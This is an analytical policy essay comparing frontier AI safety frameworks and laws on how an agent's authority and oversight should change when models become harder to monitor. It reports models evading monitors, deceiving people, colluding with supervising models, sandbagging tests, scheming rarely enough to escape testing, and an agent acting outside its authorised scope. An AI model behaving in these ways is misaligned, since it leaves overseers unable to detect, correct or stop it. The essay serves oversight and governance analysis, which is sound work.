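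METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood that December. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The usual condition is that a model has a dangerous capability and the developer does not yet have adequate protection against it. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI explicitly list misalignment or loss of control as a threat, although some others include related abilities, such as a model copying itself to new servers.

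### Promises, duties and advice

A developer's framework is ordinarily a voluntary commitment that the developer can change. California's Senate Bill 53, in a provision that METR quotes, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for their frontier models, but developers still choose the thresholds.

This duty applies to the less well-known of OpenAI's two frameworks, the undated *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document is the company's official framework under the California law and the public summary of how OpenAI follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, sets out OpenAI's own approach, including where it goes beyond the law. Its rule about halting development at the Critical level is therefore a voluntary commitment.

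OpenAI can revise even the framework that is tied to the law. It commits to publishing and justifying any material change within 30 days, so it could lower a standard as long as it did so openly.

The Frontier Governance Framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Nothing public suggests that the Hugging Face break-in came close to even this threshold. Under both documents, such an incident matters mainly as evidence that a far worse one is possible. An agent could act outside its authorised scope many times without causing harm on the scale these frameworks are meant to prevent.

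The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The joint guidance from the Five Eyes security agencies is advice, and the White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary commitment.

### Why hacking skill triggers safeguards against the model itself

The OpenAI Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs stronger security. Only the cyber entry also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and OpenAI must have these in place before it uses the model internally on a large scale.

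OpenAI's reason is that a model that can get past its sandbox or monitors and work for long periods without direction could undermine the company's ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". Becoming better at hacking might also make a model better at switching off the software that monitors for chemical weapons, while becoming better at chemistry does not.

For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI has to establish one or more of five claims about the model:

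- It cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It applies human values in new situations, even without instructions.
- It follows instructions, including vague ones, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and AI monitors detect harmful actions and prevent them.
- It lacks the access it would need, because of its permissions and the design of the system.

OpenAI could support the last claim, about authority and isolation, by limiting an agent's internet access, credentials, files and ability to keep information between tasks. To test those limits, it could have the model try to break a deliberately weakened copy of them. If the model fails, OpenAI has some reason to trust the real limits, at least until it trains a more skilled model.

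The tests for the claim about oversight are more demanding. Testers can train an agent to be as hostile as possible, or play a hostile agent themselves, and the monitors should catch its harmful behaviour with "a high recall rate", meaning they miss little of it. When a monitor raises an alarm, either software blocks the action or studies must show that people with suitable expertise reliably understand such alarms and act before significant harm occurs. A good study ought to expose in advance the sort of confusion that delayed OpenAI's shutdown in September.

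OpenAI lists giving human reviewers the model's reasoning "faithfully and interpretably" as one of the safeguards that could support the oversight claim. The company has had less reason to rely on this safeguard since Astra, which proved harder to monitor.

The framework covers part of this problem. It has a separate category for models that undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that supervise them, or planting weaknesses in safety software. If a model at the High or Critical level shows this ability or tendency, OpenAI may require a safeguards case that holds up despite it. If a model deliberately does badly in tests, OpenAI may find a better way of testing or assume a cautiously high level of ability.

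### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra close to that level, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It promised a new version that would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

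Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. It does not appear to have since published the new version, in which it had expected to set rules for the model.

OpenAI has filled part of the gap with blog posts. Its August post set rules for monitoring and isolation, and its November post on managing risk described the reviews that a model must pass. Both are more specific than the Preparedness Framework about what OpenAI does with a model like Astra. But the framework has a formal procedure for changes, in which OpenAI's safety advisory group reviews each proposal and makes a recommendation. Neither post commits OpenAI to following that procedure before it changes the new rules.

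### Scales for models that can evade monitoring

The Frontier Governance Framework deals with monitoring more directly. It defines *loss of control* as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It divides the risk into three tiers, each combining a level of ability with a level of evasion.

| Tier | Ability | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
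| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

At Tier 3, OpenAI recognises that a model could become too stealthy for the company's monitors to be reliable. Most of OpenAI's other rules depend on somebody noticing when a model misbehaves.

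Whether Astra already belongs in Tier 2 depends partly on how strictly one reads "reliably". Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, mostly in tests that told it to try. That could fall short of Tier 2 on a strict reading, but a cautious reader could still place Astra in the tier. OpenAI has sometimes erred on the side of caution itself, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

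The scale also assumes that models get better at evading monitoring as their general ability rises. It has no obvious tier for a model that is worse than an expert at most work but very good at hiding what it does, or for one that outperforms every expert but writes down everything it intends to do. Separate scales for ability and monitorability would let a developer see that monitorability had fallen even if general ability had barely changed.

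OpenAI decides what to do with a model by judging the risk that remains after its safeguards, and the model's tier does not itself lead to any specific action. OpenAI does not release the model if the remaining risk is too high. Development and internal use may continue if the risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI could refuse to let them continue, but the framework does not describe what would then happen to a training run already under way. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for the part about self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

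Google DeepMind had already faced the same problem. The version of its framework that METR compared includes capability levels for misalignment as well as misuse. In February 2025, the company introduced two misalignment levels, based on a model's ability to understand its own situation and get round oversight. At the first level, Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would seriously undermine human control, and it suggests automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the second, it cannot rule this out even with that monitoring. It offers no established remedy for the second level, saying only that further safeguards may be needed and that research on them is continuing.

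Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed a good deal since METR's comparison, which used version 2.2. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and withdrew its pledge to pause in dangerous circumstances. The policy now relies more on published risk reports, in which Anthropic explains the risks of its models and why it considers those risks acceptable. Outsiders can learn from a risk report how well monitoring works, which they can't from a pledge alone, but the report doesn't commit Anthropic in advance to stopping if monitoring works badly. The law that Amodei has proposed could take part of the decision to stop away from the company.

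### What governments require and recommend

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty on human oversight. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces, which can lead an employee to click "allow" by reflex. The oversight measures must match the system's risk and autonomy.

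The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so companies don't have to comply with them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the agents discussed here, because the Act mostly classifies systems by what people use them for rather than how capable they are. An agent that acts as a safety component of a power grid could be high-risk, but the retailer's test agent almost certainly would not be, however good it was at breaking into systems. Under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cyber security do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

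The code of practice instead requires developers who sign it to base their risk tiers on a model's capabilities. Under the measure quoted by METR, they must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may also take into account the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. A developer could therefore base a tier on monitorability, as OpenAI has partly done, but the measure does not require this.

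The code also obliges developers to keep their reasoning up to date. OpenAI says it will revise its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, which could happen after a serious incident or further training that changes the model's abilities. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip that update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases models often could use this exception regularly, leaving the older model's report unchanged while customers continue to use the model.

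The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 is the most practical of the public documents, but it is not binding. It advises reducing an agent's access after failures, which links oversight directly to the agent's authority.

Companies that signed the White House accord promised to let outsiders check their work. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessment of its safety controls. thezvi thinks this plausibly satisfies the accord. One of the claims Apollo Research will test is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert them. Testing this comes close to an outside measurement of monitorability, but OpenAI has not announced what it would do if Apollo found the claim false.

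The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned in February that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The report sets out evidence for governments but does not recommend particular policies or impose duties.

### Does worse monitoring mean less authority?

None of these frameworks clearly requires restricting or suspending an agent when measurements show that it has become harder to monitor, although several contain rules that could lead to one or the other. Suppose a developer's monitors catch 95% of an agent's out-of-scope actions, but only 80% of those taken by the next version, which is better at breaking into systems. A cautious principal would give the new version less authority or stop using it until the monitors improved.

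The closest rule in the Preparedness Framework is that OpenAI reviews its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. After such a review, OpenAI might decide that the new version needs tighter permissions, or it might leave the permissions as they are and rely on another of the five claims, for example that the model is well aligned.

The evidence for the alignment claim comes partly from monitoring. The framework accepts a lack of significant alignment failures in earlier use as one kind of support, and people find those failures through monitoring, user reports and manual inspection. If the monitors get worse, they find fewer failures, and the model looks better aligned. OpenAI could then replace a weakened claim about oversight with a claim about alignment that seems stronger because the monitors got worse. To prevent this, a developer would need evidence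 of alignment that does not depend on the same monitors, such as the results of the honeypot test.

The rule that OpenAI set in August for its most serious alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. This is a good rule, but it has a similar weakness. It takes effect only after an alert, so it stops fewer breaches as monitors miss more of them.

The reviews that OpenAI described in November are more promising. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before release, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Reviewers consider whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. If monitorability fell, they could withhold a permission or keep the model in research, but OpenAI has not published a level at which they must do so.

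This leaves developers considerable discretion. For example, OpenAI released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although each was in some respects harder to monitor than the model before it. Those decisions may have been reasonable, since Astra also behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests.

Article 14 is stricter for the systems it covers. A high-risk system that people can no longer oversee effectively does not meet the legal requirement, whatever its developer believes about its alignment. But the Article does not specify what detection rate counts as effective, and somebody would still have to discover that oversight had failed.

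OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would come closest to a general rule. OpenAI wants limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, OpenAI thinks monitorability and alignment should guide immediate decisions about development. The proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki. A News reports that Pachocki called for developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

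Under such an agreement, a developer whose monitors were getting worse could not move to the next level of capability. But the proposal has no agreed figures or signatories yet. It also mainly covers building the next model, so an agent already in use might keep all its permissions while its monitors got worse.

A rule for agents in use could be simple. In the worked example at the start, monitors that caught 95% of the later agent's out-of-scope actions missed 2.5 a day. If they caught only 80%, they would miss 10 a day. To get back to 2.5, the company could cut the agent's 10 million actions a day to 2.5 million, or narrow its permissions until it took a quarter as many out-of-scope actions. More generally, if the company will accept m missed actions a day, the agent may take at most m ÷ (p × (1 − d)) actions a day, where p is the share of actions that are out of scope and d is the share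 of those that monitors catch.

Such a rule would need good estimates of p and d, which are hard to obtain for rare misbehaviour. It would also need a separate limit for severe actions, because one missed attack on a bank could do more damage than thousands of trivial errors. A company unsure of d could deliberately use a low figure, just as OpenAI uses a cautious estimate of ability for a model that might be underperforming on purpose.

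When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it already records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. One such condition could be that monitors catch less than a stated share of planted test cases. OpenAI would then have decided before the release what evidence should make it reconsider.

### The missing level of assurance

Critics think the frameworks lack such figures. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the April 2025 version's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, a subject the previous version covered in only one sentence. But the post argues that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it names safeguards without setting a level of assurance.

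The standard for a High model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. As the critic points out, that sounds right for any dangerous model, because it doesn't define how much risk reduction is sufficient. The requirement for monitors with high recall is also vague, since a developer could describe either 90% or 99.9% as high. If an agent takes 50 out-of-scope actions a day, monitors with 90% recall miss five a day, while monitors with 99.9% recall miss one every 20 days.

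The critic also objects that OpenAI may rely on an unspecified selection of the five claims, and is most concerned about the two based on alignment. Tests of behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none of them happens during testing. The claims about oversight and restricted access seem more promising to the critic, who nevertheless expects OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws. (The critic also regards OpenAI as untrustworthy on safety and considers other companies' frameworks inadequate too, so some of these doubts are about whether any written rule would bind the company.)

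OpenAI and the critic disagree about what the 2025 revision achieved. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI claimed that it had introduced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework's text partly supports this claim and goes further than the critic allows. For each safeguard it selects, OpenAI has to identify a way to measure how well the safeguard works and a threshold the safeguard must meet. The framework therefore requires a level of assurance, but OpenAI chooses that level case by case and does not have to publish it in advance. An outsider cannot tell whether the threshold for a monitor is 90% or 99.9%, or whether OpenAI lowered it when a new model failed to meet it.

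OpenAI defends this flexibility by arguing that the science is too young for fixed standards. It describes the safeguards in the Preparedness Framework as examples and notes that many of the techniques need further research. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it treats fully rigorous safety cases as a goal, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

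This is a fair argument against writing a permanent figure into law. If the law required monitors to catch 99% of bad actions in a standard test, developers could end up tuning their monitors to that test, and a passing score would be little evidence that the monitors would catch an agent that misbehaved in a new way. Regulators would also struggle to choose a good number because developers cannot yet measure how much their monitors miss in real use.

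That argument is weaker against provisional figures that a developer publishes before each release and revises openly. OpenAI already sets warning scores in advance for its tests of dangerous capability, even though those tests are imperfect. It could do the same for monitorability, and explain its decision whenever it released a model that fell below the score. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their frameworks. Their example shows that companies can commit to numbers while the science is still developing, though not that those particular numbers are good ones.

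### The frameworks compared

| Framework and date | Force | What sets it in motion | Authority and oversight | If monitoring gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Promise | High or Critical capability | Restricted access and effective oversight are two of five claims OpenAI can rely on | OpenAI reviews its safeguards |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, undated | California law requires OpenAI to follow it | Mainly the release of a frontier model | Safeguards in proportion to risk; a scale that includes evasion of monitoring | May raise the model's tier; no release if OpenAI judges the risk too high |
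| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, revised February 2026 | Promise | Anthropic's assessment of its models' risks | Published risk reports explain the safeguards | Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier pledge to pause |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version compared in December 2025 | Promise | Critical capability levels, including some for misalignment | Automated monitoring of reasoning at the first level of evasion | Further safeguards may be needed; research continues |
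| EU AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding | High-risk use | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | A system that people cannot oversee effectively does not comply |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Measurable risk tiers based on capability | The developer may have to update its risk report |
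| Five Eyes joint guidance, May 2026 | Advice | An organisation's use of AI agents | Little access at first, human approval for high-impact actions, protected logs | Organisations should reduce access after failures |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | Review of evidence | None | No requirements | No requirements |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | A company's signature | Independent assessment of safety controls | No announced consequence |
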